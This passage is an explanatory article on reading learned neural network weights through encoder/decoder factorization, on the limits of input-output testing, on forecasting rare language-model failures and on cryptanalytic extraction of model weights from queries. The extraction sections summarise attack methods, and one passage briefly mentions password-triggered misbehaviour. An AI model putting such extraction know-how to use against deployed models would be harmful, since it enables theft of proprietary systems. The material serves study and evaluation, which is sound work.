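# Reading learned connection weights through decoding functions: what it can and cannot reveal

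## What it means to ask which function a network computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small, nearly identical steps, each performed by a unit. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a connection weight, adds up the products plus a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve (the nonlinearity). The result is the unit's activity, which machine-learning papers call "activation". Units are arranged in layers, and the activities of one layer serve as inputs to the next. People choose this arrangement, called the architecture, but a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

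Reading a network's learned weights means using them to work out what the network does with its inputs. One method comes from neuroscience, where the activity is a neuron's firing rate and the weight is the strength of a synapse. In *Neural Engineering*, Eliasmith and Anderson (2003) proposed splitting a learned weight matrix into two sets of numbers, encoders and decoders, and treating the decoders as specifying a function. Interpreting the decoders this way depends on what is meant by "the function" of a network, and the phrase can mean more than one thing.

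### A network of three units

Suppose a network has one input, a number *x* between −1 and 1, and three units. Each unit multiplies *x* by its weight, adds its bias, and squares the result. Working networks use other nonlinearities, but squaring keeps the arithmetic exact. Unit A has weight 1 and bias 1, so its activity is (1 + *x*)². Unit B has weight −1 and bias 1, so its activity is (1 − *x*)². Unit C has weight 0 and bias 1, so its activity is always 1.

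A unit's tuning curve is its activity as a function of the input. The term comes from experiments in which a researcher shows an animal, for example, a bar at a series of angles and plots how fast a neuron fires at each one. The middle columns of the table give the three tuning curves at five points. The last two columns give an output unit's weighted sum of the activities for two choices of weights.

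| *x* | A | B | C | ¼A − ¼B | ½A + ½B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same three activities yield *x* under one set of output weights and *x*² under the other.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks which function a network computes may want to know its output for every possible input, its behaviour on the inputs it receives in use, the algorithm that produces the output, or what the inputs and outputs stand for.

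A network's weights (including biases), architecture and nonlinearity together determine its output for every possible input. Anyone who has them can run the network on any input (a forward pass). Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that the trained weights and the elementary operations amount to a complete description in this sense. For the three-unit network, two lines of algebra turn that description into the formula *x*². For a large network, nobody can survey the outputs for all inputs, because even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions. Even following the steps for one input can be hard for a reader who has only the numbers. *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports that a language model could simulate a toy network from its weights only when the researchers spelled out the computation step by step.

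A network's behaviour in use depends on the input distribution (which inputs occur, and how often), which the weights do not contain. Suppose the network that gives *x*² only receives the inputs 0 and 1. Both numbers equal their own squares, so "it passes its input along unchanged" describes the behaviour perfectly. The input distribution also affects the straight line that best fits the network's output. If inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, that line is flat, at ⅓, and the output seems not to depend on the input. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same weights give the line *x* − ⅙, which has a slope of 1. Eliasmith and Anderson describe a laboratory case in which a neuron fires most strongly when an animal sees a face at a certain orientation. In every picture the eyes point straight ahead, so the orientation of the eyes would explain the firing equally well. Separating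 the two explanations requires pictures in which the eyes also point in other directions.

Knowing which function a network computes is not enough to identify its algorithm. A single unit with weight 1 and bias 0 computes *x*² for every input, just as the three-unit network does, so even a complete table of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) makes the same distinction using the example of cochlear implants. An engineer can aim to reproduce a healthy system's input-output behaviour, and that may be enough for knowing what the system computes, though not how. The paper then turns to the three levels at which the cognitive scientist David Marr wanted to describe such systems: the problem solved, the algorithm, and the physical parts that carry it out.

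The weights help here, since they differ between the two squaring networks. But a list of weights describes an algorithm poorly. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how a trained image classifier works, despite having every number in it. Explaining the algorithm also requires choosing intermediate quantities, such as "the sum of A and B", and showing some evidence that the network's later steps depend on them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover such algorithms from a network's internal parts.

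Such an account may still not be the only one that fits. Pruss (2020) argues in a blog post that even after we settle what a calculator's inputs and outputs mean, several descriptions of its algorithm remain possible. The designer's intentions usually determine which is correct, but Pruss imagines an engineer who never decided how to interpret the voltages. A trained network presents the same problem, because the training procedure has no intentions about the network's intermediate values.

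Which function a system computes can depend on what its inputs and outputs stand for. The standard illustration is a logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if high means "true", but "or" if high means "false". Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that, with some exceptions, the dynamics of a physical system do not determine which function it computes. This difficulty is mild at the inputs and outputs of an artificial network, because its builders normally know what the pixels and labels mean, but it is more serious in the middle layers and anywhere in a brain.

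Eliasmith and Anderson face this difficulty with a population of neurons from which an observer can decode either eye velocity or its square. They propose that the population represents whichever quantity all the other decodable quantities are functions of, but admit that this does not quite settle the matter. They choose velocity because physics uses velocities rather than squared velocities, and they think neuroscience should do the same. This reason comes from outside the network, and inspecting the weights could not have supplied it. They also warn against assuming that a neuron represents everything that changes its firing. A blow to the head changes firing, perhaps systematically, but nothing later in the system uses the change as information about blows.

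### Curved encoding, linear decoding

The encoders and decoders come from communications engineering, where a code consists of a rule for writing a message and a rule for getting it back. Eliasmith and Anderson introduce the idea with the circuit that digitises sound, which turns a voltage into binary digits. The rule for setting each digit is nonlinear, because a digit flips on and off again as the voltage rises. Getting the number back takes only a weighted sum of the digits. For example, 1101 stands for 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13.

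Their account of neurons has the same shape. Encoding is the step from the represented quantity *x* to the activity of unit *i*:

$$a_i(x) = G_i\left[\alpha_i\,(e_i \cdot x) + b_i\right]$$

Here $G_i$ is the nonlinearity, $\alpha_i$ a gain and $b_i$ a bias. The encoder $e_i$ gives the direction of the represented quantity that drives the unit. When *x* is a single number there are only two directions, so unit A above has encoder +1 and unit B has encoder −1. Decoding is a weighted sum,

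$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_i d_i\, a_i(x)$$

in which the multipliers $d_i$ are the decoders. The sum, taken as a function of *x*, is the decoding function: the tuning curves added together, each multiplied by its decoder. In the table, the decoders (¼, −¼, 0) give the decoding function *x*, and (½, ½, −1) give *x*². Nengo's *NEF summary*, a tutorial for simulation software built on these ideas, runs the same demonstration with 30 spiking model neurons. The spikes stay exactly as they were, and a new set of decoders turns an estimate of the signal into an estimate of its square.

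A weighted sum of tuning curves can be curved because the tuning curves themselves are. If they were all straight lines, every weighted sum would be a straight line too. When they are curved, their bends can cancel or add up. An appendix to the book works this out for two mirror-image units with tuning curves $G(x)$ and $G(-x)$. Written as power series, the two curves have the same even terms (the constant, *x*², *x*⁴) and opposite odd terms (*x*, *x*³). Subtracting one from the other removes the even terms and leaves something close to a straight line, which is how the book uses the pair. Adding them removes the odd terms and leaves a symmetrical bowl. More units with bends in different places make more shapes possible, whereas a hundred copies of one tuning curve would only give scaled versions of that curve.

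For a chosen target function *f*, Eliasmith and Anderson find the decoders by least squares. They minimise the squared difference between *f*(*x*) and the weighted sum, averaged over the range of *x*, and the solution is

$$d = \Gamma^{-1}\Upsilon, \qquad \Gamma_{ij} = \langle a_i\,a_j\rangle, \qquad \Upsilon_i = \langle a_i\, f\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over *x*. The matrix Γ measures how much each pair of tuning curves overlaps, and Υ how much each tuning curve overlaps with the target. If the activities are noisy, the noise variance goes onto the diagonal of Γ, which penalises large decoders that would amplify the noise. A footnote adds that the average may give some inputs more weight than others. By default the book counts all inputs in the range equally, and that is itself an assumption about the input distribution.

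A network layer can't compute every function accurately. An analysis of 200 units with broad, nearly straight tuning curves found that the functions they support best are roughly a constant, a straight line and a parabola, in that order, and that more complex polynomials are increasingly unreliable. Units with bell-shaped tuning curves are better suited to wave-like functions and do worse on a straight line. The tuning curves therefore limit what the next layer can receive, whatever the outgoing weights are.

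For real neurons, the book reports that nonlinear decoding generally adds less than 5% to the information recovered, so there is little to gain from a decoder more complex than a weighted sum. For an artificial network, the reason to use weighted sums is simpler: the next unit takes a weighted sum of the activities before applying its own nonlinearity.

### Where the decoders are

Nothing in a network stores the decoders. Suppose the next layer contains a unit *j* with gain $\alpha_j$ and encoder $e_j$, and this unit is to respond to the decoded quantity $\hat{f}(x)$. Putting the weighted sum into the encoding formula gives, inside the unit's nonlinearity,

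$$\alpha_j e_j \sum_i d_i\,a_i(x) + b_j = \sum_i \left(\alpha_j e_j d_i\right) a_i(x) + b_j$$

so the connection from unit *i* to unit *j* has the weight $w_{ji} = \alpha_j e_j d_i$. The network contains only this product. If the receiving unit has gain 2 and encoder +1, the decoders for *x*² turn into the weights 1, 1 and −2. But a unit with gain 1 that receives 2*x*² has exactly those weights as well. An analyst who starts from the weights must therefore decide on the encoders, gains included, before the decoders have definite values. That decision is the encoding assumption.

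Eliasmith and Anderson say that the decoders have "no directly observable counterpart" and that nobody can read them unequivocally off the weights. Changing a single weight alters both the function the connection computes and the tuning curve of the receiving unit. According to a reply in *Basic questions on how NEF represents quantities*, a thread on Nengo's user forum, encoders and decoders do not really exist in the biological network and are mathematical constructs for understanding it. The activities and the weights still constrain them heavily, as the formula shows.

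### A principled guess

Reading learned weights through decoding functions was a by-product of the Neural Engineering Framework, as the approach of the 2003 book became known. The framework itself works from functions to weights. The modeller states what each population represents and which function should connect them, then uses least squares to find the connection weights. Stewart (2012), in *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework*, calls it a neural compiler, after the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Eliasmith and Anderson count it as an advantage that their modeller need not analyse a trained network, which in their experience often proves "a momentous or fruitless undertaking".

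They reverse the procedure only in the last chapter, where they take weights that a learning rule has produced, assume encoders, solve for the decoders and look at the function these compute. They hope for "a principled guess at the function of a set of learned weights", which is appropriately modest. When Eliasmith compares the framework to a compiler in his later draft chapter *An introduction to brain building*, he cautions that it does not specify what a system does and that the modeller has to supply this. An analyst working backwards from the weights has to supply it too, as a hypothesis about what the layers represent. According to Bekolay, Bergstra and colleagues (2013), in *Nengo*, the framework had not yet gathered significant empirical support as a theory of the brain. The algebra of encoders and decoders does not depend on that theory, and it applies to an artificial network whether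 or not brains work this way.

People want such a guess because learning produces weights that nobody designed. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but what it learns is stored in millions of weights. They doubt that those weights have a short description. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, and networks that classify everyday photographs are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording advise studying the learning rule and the architecture instead. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that although no one can guarantee a satisfying description of every trained network, it is reasonable to expect at least one that is shorter than the full list of weights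 and activities.

For a single pair of layers, a function can easily be a shorter description than a full list of the connection weights. Two populations of 200 units have 40,000 connections between them, but if the guessed function is right, a formula as short as *x* or *x*² can describe what all those connections together pass on.

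## What input-output tests can settle before the weights are opened

Anyone who can run a network can check a guess such as "it computes *x*²" without looking at the weights, by feeding in some numbers and comparing each output with the square of its input. One mismatch refutes the guess, but matches support it only together with some assumption about what kind of function the network could compute. That support is about as strong as the assumption.

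### Rivals that pass every test

Suppose a network returns 1, 0 and 1 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The function *x*² fits these results, and so does

$$x^2 + 5x(x-1)(x+1)$$

because the second term is zero at all three points. At 0.5 the first function gives 0.25 and the second gives −1.625. A fourth test at 0.5 would separate them, but multiplying the extra term by (*x* − 0.5) produces a new rival that agrees with *x*² on all four tests. The same trick works for any finite list of tests. Since the 5 could be any other number, the surviving rivals between them allow every possible output at an untested input.

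A network with *n* binary inputs and one binary output has 2ⁿ possible input patterns. The output for each pattern can be 0 or 1, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions the network might compute. Each test on a new pattern fixes one output and halves the number of candidates, leaving $2^{2^n - m}$ after *m* different tests. With ten inputs there are 1,024 patterns, and after 1,000 tests nearly 17 million functions still fit. Exactly half of them give 1 on any particular untested pattern, so without a further assumption the test results don't help predict its output.

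### Machines with memory

Recurrent networks carry activity over from one input to the next, so their output depends on earlier inputs. Edward Moore analysed systems of this kind in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states and reads one symbol at a time. The symbol and the current state determine the next state, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have produced the same results, although some further experiment could distinguish them from the original. For example, another machine could behave like the original for as many steps as the experiment lasted and differently afterwards.

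The rival needs extra states to count those steps, so a known limit on the number of states eventually rules it out. Moore showed that an experimenter who knows such a limit can identify a machine with a finite experiment, up to the labels of its states, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other and no two of its states behave alike.

A finite experiment can still be very long. A lock that opens after six correct digits in a row needs only seven states, but a stream must be about a million digits long to contain every possible code. A recurrent network on a computer also has a limited number of states, because the computer stores each activity in a fixed number of bits. But for 100 units with 16 bits each, the limit is 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, which is too high to help in practice. Even a small counter network can have a period too long for any permitted run to show.

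### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) describes what at first seems to be another pair of rival functions. In his example, a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as the function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of the person's past answers fit both "plus" and "quus", but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

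Kripke then argues that no fact about the person, including facts about the mechanism that produces their answers, settles which function they meant. A physical mechanism can only handle numbers up to some size, whereas plus covers all of them. The mechanism also makes mistakes, and nobody can call an output a mistake without first deciding which function the mechanism ought to compute. Kripke doesn't accept simplicity as grounds for choosing plus either. Simplicity may be a reason to prefer one hypothesis to another, but the sceptic claims that there is no fact for the hypotheses to be about.

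A trained network's weights determine whether its output for 68 and 57 is 125 or 5, and one forward pass is enough to find out. Whether 5 would be an error depends instead on what the people who trained the network wanted, much as the correct description of Pruss's calculator depended on its designer. Reading the weights may expose a quus-like exception that every test missed, but the analyst still needs a reason from outside the network to call it a fault.

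### What a clean record is worth

Random tests can put an upper bound on a network's failure rate, but they can't prove that the rate is zero. The bound requires the test inputs to be drawn independently, but it needs no assumption about the shape of the function. If a network fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independently drawn inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

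The bound holds only if the test inputs are independent draws from the input distribution that matters. A list of cases that an engineer thought up does not qualify, however long it is. The bound also does not carry over to another distribution. For example, a network that computes *x*² + 5*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) passes any number of tests of whether it squares its input if the inputs are always −1, 0 or 1. A 0.1% bound may also not be low enough, since a service that answers a billion requests a day could satisfy it and still fail nearly a million times daily. Getting the bound down to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

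### Estimating failures that testers have not seen

This shortfall matters most for language models, since developers typically test them on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then deploy them to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge the gap by extrapolation. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording a pass or a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. In most experiments they calculated a proxy for this chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next piece of text, which takes far less computation than sampling a million answers.

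They then asked how quickly the worst prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large *n*

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

with constants *C* and *c* that the researchers fitted to the ten highest scores in the test set. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. A behaviour that looked negligible in testing would then turn up easily in use.

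When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can help in deciding whether to worry, but they are not guarantees. They assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. They are also sensitive to which prompts are in the test set, because so few points determine the fitted curve. In the experiments on the single worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

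*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, which works when the behaviour can be more or less severe. The researchers draw a batch of prompts, find the severity that only a fixed share of the answers reach, and generate new prompts whose answers are at least that severe. They repeat this until some answers cross the threshold of interest, then multiply the shares together. If two rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the last batch crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The method produced estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones for excessively long answers, and also tested the open-weight models for repetitive answers.

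The probabilities in this case refer to artificial prompts. The procedure uses another language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text, and a different helper model gives a different prompt distribution and different estimates. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the result as a property of the model together with the prompt distribution, and warn against reading it as a rate in real use. They also explain why automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a model fail, is no substitute. It can show that a failure exists, but its success rate does not measure how common failures are, because the search moves towards prompts that cause them.

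Both methods depend on warning signs. A network that misbehaves only after one exact password may not show even a slight tendency to misbehave after similar strings, so there is nothing to extrapolate from and no gradient of severity to follow. It is also hard to produce examples of a rare behaviour on demand. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that sample such examples from a language model, reports that no training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by ordinary sampling and trains the model on them. That baseline works only if ordinary sampling finds some examples.

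### Recovering the weights from queries

Input-output tests can reveal much more than a failure rate if we assume something about the network's architecture. The most common simple nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero if its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off.

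A network with a single unit that computes 3 × ReLU(2*x* − 1) outputs zero up to *x* = ½, after which its output rises with slope 6. A few well-placed queries reveal where the slope changes and how steep it becomes, which determines the whole function. But no query can distinguish this network from one that computes 6 × ReLU(*x* − ½), because the two agree everywhere. The output of a ReLU network never changes when you multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, or when you reorder the units in a layer. Knowing the weights "up to symmetry" means knowing them except for such changes.

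Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that queries can often recover deep ReLU networks to this extent. Their algorithm searches for creases along lines through the input space by comparing slopes between neighbouring points and subdividing wherever the slopes differ. A first-layer unit's crease runs straight through the whole space, and its position gives the unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign. A later unit's crease bends where it crosses an earlier unit's crease, and the size of the bend gives the connection weight between the two units. For networks whose layers all have the same width, the expected number of queries for the first layer is only slightly larger than the network's total number of weights and biases. In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of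 two-layer networks.

Input-output tests can't recover every weight. If a unit is active only when a certain unit in the layer before it is inactive, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on any output. Knowing the architecture also doesn't rule out every other network that fits the test results. Three ReLU units are enough to make a spike that is narrower than the gap between two tests and zero everywhere else. The proof assumes that the search has found the relevant creases, but the search can miss a pair that lies very close together between query points.

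Cryptographers have since taken up the problem, treating the weights as a secret key. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered about 100,000 parameters of a digit-reading network with roughly 3 million (2²¹·⁵) queries. The extracted network's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. They had to know the architecture, choose inputs freely and receive the complete output as a 64-bit number.

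Deeper networks are much harder to recover. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports recovering a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, but Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment took the absolute values of the weights as given and recovered only their signs. They found that the existing method for recovering the absolute values failed in practice after about three layers. Their own attack recovers weights from queries without being given their absolute values, and it works through eight layers with only eight units each. The resulting copy has a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

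Extraction takes more queries when the outputs are less informative. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume that a query returns only the name of the winning class, such as "dog". For the first layer of a small network, with 64 inputs and 64 units, they needed about 20 million queries, or around 5,000 for each weight or bias, compared with about 30 in the 2020 attack. Those queries still left the signs undetermined. The second layer took 1.8 billion queries, and the third took 4.9 billion for only 26 of its 64 units.

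Depth brings another obstacle, which Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, traced to units that are almost always active. An attacker learns about a unit by finding inputs at which it switches on or off, and in deeper layers some units switch so rarely that the expected number of queries grows exponentially with depth. If a unit never switches, this method cannot recover its weights, however many queries the attacker makes. Ito and colleagues instead recover the combined effect of such units from the next layer, which gives a copy that matches the original as long as those units stay active. This copy is nearly as good as the original for someone who wants to steal a working model, but it lacks the information needed by someone who worries about the one input that switches a unit off.

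Researchers have recently extended recovery to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer, which mixes information between positions in a text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. An attention layer has one or more parallel parts called heads. Recovering a single head takes on the order of *d*² queries if each position holds *d* numbers, according to the summary of earlier work in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026). *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that when there are several heads, different parameters can give exactly the same function, so in general queries can't identify the parameters uniquely.

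Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, nevertheless recovered complete blocks of up to 1.05 million parameters, with eight heads, except for differences in the weights that don't affect the output. At the largest size they needed only 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, which is possible because every query returns 256 numbers. The copy's relative error on new inputs was negligible with 64-bit arithmetic and at most 0.8% in the least precise 16-bit format. A head's query and key matrices, which together determine how strongly one position attends to another, affect the output only through their product. An attacker can therefore recover the product but not the individual matrices, just as connection weights determine the product of encoder and decoder but not either one separately.

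These conditions differ greatly from those of an ordinary chat service. The blocks were synthetic, and the attacker could feed arbitrary vectors into one block and observe its output. Someone typing into a language model can only send the first block inputs drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and sees the result only after it has passed through many more blocks.

Even a perfect recovery produces only a list of weights, which an analyst with access to the network has from the start. These results show that, when the conditions hold, complete input-output behaviour determines the weights up to changes that don't affect the function. Having the weights saves the analyst the queries, reveals units that almost never switch, and shows which of several equivalent arrangements the network uses.

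### When to test and when to open the weights

It is sensible to test whenever the question concerns inputs that the analyst can supply or sample. Testing can show what the network does with a particular input, and which of two proposed functions is wrong if the analyst can find an input on which they differ. It can also show roughly how often the network fails on requests like those of the past month. With 3,000 requests drawn at random from the logs and a reliable way to mark the answers, an engineer can bound that failure rate directly, which would not be possible from the weights alone.

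The weights are needed when the question covers inputs that testers cannot list and are unlikely to sample, such as an unknown password or a sequence too long to run. They are also needed for questions about the algorithm, since a three-unit network and a single squaring unit can do equally well on every test. Reading the weights does not guarantee an answer, and even with all of them available, it is difficult to prove that a network never behaves in a certain way.

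Testing first also makes a later reading of the weights easier to judge. An analyst who already has a few hundred test results can discard any proposed function that contradicts them, then use the weights to choose better tests. For example, an analyst who finds the term 5*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) in a network can see that tests at −1, 0 and 1 missed it because it is zero there, and that 0.5 is a good input to test.

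## Factoring a learned weight matrix into encoders and decoders

Input-output tests apply to a whole network, so an analyst who wants to know what one layer passes to the next needs the weights between them. Sometimes these weights are already decoders. In the three-unit network that computes *x*², for example, the output weights are the decoders because the output is a weighted sum of the activities. *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015) similarly compares the weights into the hidden units of a feedforward network with two layers of weights to encoders, and the weights out of them to decoders. Between two layers of nonlinear units, however, a single matrix combines the decoders of the sending units with the encoders of the receiving units, and factoring the matrix means splitting it back into those two parts.

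The method that Eliasmith and Anderson sketched in 2003 comes down to six steps:

1. List the tuning curves of the sending units, *a*(*x*).
2. State the encoders of the receiving units, as the rows of a matrix *E*.
3. Write the weight matrix as *W* = *ED*, where *D* holds the unknown decoders.
4. Solve for the decoders with *D* = *E*⁺*W*, where *E*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *E*.
5. Plot the decoding functions, *f*(*x*) = *D a*(*x*).
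6. Multiply *E* by *D* and compare the product with *W*.

The matrix *W* supplies neither the tuning curves nor the encoders. An analyst can measure the tuning curves by running the earlier part of the network on inputs for which *x* is known, but must assume the encoders.

### A worked example

Suppose the sending layer has two ReLU units with activities max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), where *x* lies between −1 and 1. One unit responds only to positive values and the other only to negative ones. They connect to three receiving units through the weights

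$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row holds the weights into one receiving unit. An analyst can work out the total input to each unit before choosing encoders, because it depends only on the weights and the tuning curves. Unit 1 receives max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*), which is *x*. Unit 2 receives the sum of the two activities, which is |*x*|, and unit 3 receives 2 max(0, *x*), which is *x* + |*x*|. An analyst might stop here with three receiving units, but with 200 there would be 200 curves to look at. The analyst can then factor the matrix to find out whether a few shared functions account for all of them.

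Suppose the analyst guesses that the layer passes on two quantities, and that unit 1 responds to one of them, unit 2 to the other, and unit 3 equally to both. The encoders are then

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Stöckel and Eliasmith (2019), in *Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a computational resource in spiking neural networks*, give the general form, in which the weight matrix is the product *ED*. With *n* sending units, *m* receiving units and *d* represented quantities, the encoder matrix *E* has *m* rows and *d* columns, and the decoder matrix *D* has *d* rows and *n* columns. When *d* is small, the two factors contain far fewer numbers than the full weight matrix. A short script in Nengo's *The NEF algorithm* connects 50 neurons to 40 others to compute *x*². The 2,000 weights come from 50 decoders and 40 encoders.

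Before factoring *W*, an analyst should check whether the weights include the receiving neurons' gains. Nengo's script applies each receiving neuron's gain after the weighted sum, so the weights don't include it and the encoders are +1 or −1. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Adamiat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the gain in each weight. If *W* includes the gains and *E* doesn't, the rows of *W* differ in scale in ways *E* cannot reproduce, and a correct guess about the function will look wrong. Nengo's script also stores the weights with one row per sending neuron, so an analyst would have to transpose that matrix first.

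The weights can also include the receiving neurons' biases. Real neurons generally lack a strong source of constant input, so Stöckel and Eliasmith also describe solving for weights that supply a neuron's whole input current, including the bias. Such a matrix transmits a constant as well as the intended function, so *E* needs an extra column for the biases. If several sending populations connect to the same receiving units, the analyst can factor each block of weights with the same *E*, and the decoded functions add up. Two separate populations, one for *x* and one for *y*, can therefore deliver *x*² + *y* but not the product *xy*, which requires sending units that respond to both.

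### Solving for the decoders

If *E* were a number, dividing *W* by it would give *D*. Some square matrices can be divided out in a similar way by multiplying by their inverse, but this *E* has three rows and two columns, so it has no inverse. The first sending unit has outgoing weights 1, 1 and 2, so its two decoders, *p* and *q*, must satisfy *p* = 1, *q* = 1 and *p* + *q* = 2. With three equations and only two unknowns, there may not be a solution. There is one here, but if the last weight were 2.3, no *p* and *q* would satisfy all three equations.

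The pseudo-inverse gives the compromise with the smallest total squared error. With a last weight of 2.3 it sets both decoders to 1.1, which misses each of the three weights by 0.1. As long as no column of *E* is a combination of the others, the formula is

$$E^{+} = (E^{\top}E)^{-1}E^{\top}$$

where $E^{\top}$ is *E* with its rows and columns swapped. For the worked example,

$$E^{+} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = E^{+}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

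Under the assumed encoders, the decoders (1, −1) give the decoding function max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x* and the decoders (1, 1) give |*x*|, so the layer passes on *x* and |*x*|. Multiplying *E* by *D* restores *W* exactly. For example, the third row is (1, −1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0).

The calculation can go wrong without any obvious sign. If two columns of *E* are nearly the same, a tiny change in the weights can produce a huge change in the decoders, because the two corresponding quantities drive the receiving units in almost the same way and are hard to tell apart. If there are fewer receiving units than assumed quantities, infinitely many sets of decoders fit the weights perfectly. The pseudo-inverse returns the smallest set, but its perfect fit is not evidence that the assumed quantities or the decoders are correct.

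### The same equation in the design direction

A designer who wants a connection to compute a chosen function also uses *W* = *ED*, but starts from the function. The decoders come from the least-squares formula $d = \Gamma^{-1}\Upsilon$, where Γ holds the average products of pairs of activities and Υ holds the average product of each activity with the target. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average square of each ReLU activity in the example is 1/6, and the average of their product is zero because the two units are never active together. If the target is *x*, Υ is (1/6, −1/6) and the decoders are (1, −1). If the target is |*x*|, Υ is (1/6, 1/6) and the decoders are (1, 1). Multiplying by the encoders gives the weight matrix above. Factoring a learned matrix reverses this procedure.

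Both directions use least squares and the pseudo-inverse, but they minimise different errors. A designer minimises the error in the function, averaged over inputs, so *D* depends partly on the tuning curves and the input distribution. An analyst minimises the error in the weights, summed over receiving units, and needs the tuning curves only afterwards, to turn *D* into a function. To find decoders, Stöckel (2021), in *Harnessing Neural Dynamics as a Computational Resource*, samples inputs, collects the sending activities in a matrix, and multiplies its pseudo-inverse, adjusted for noise, by the target values. With 20 tuning curves, the decoders had a typical error of 0.01 for *x* and 0.03 for 2*x*² − 1.

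Factoring the weights of a designed connection can recover the function it computes, but not the target its designer chose. Suppose the target for the two ReLU units had been *x*². The formula would give the decoders (¾, ¾), the best possible with these tuning curves, and the connection would pass on ¾|*x*|. An analyst who factors the weights will also find ¾|*x*|, which correctly describes what the connection does. Reporting that "the layer computes *x*²" would add a guess about its purpose.

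### Leftover weight

Suppose another analyst believes that the three receiving units respond to a single quantity, with encoders 1, 0 and 1. Now *E* is one column, and its pseudo-inverse just averages the weights into units 1 and 3:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1, -1) + (2, 0)\right] = (1.5,\ -0.5)$$

The decoding function is a line with a kink at zero, with slope ½ on the left and 1½ on the right. Nothing about the curve looks suspicious. The trouble shows only when the analyst rebuilds the matrix:

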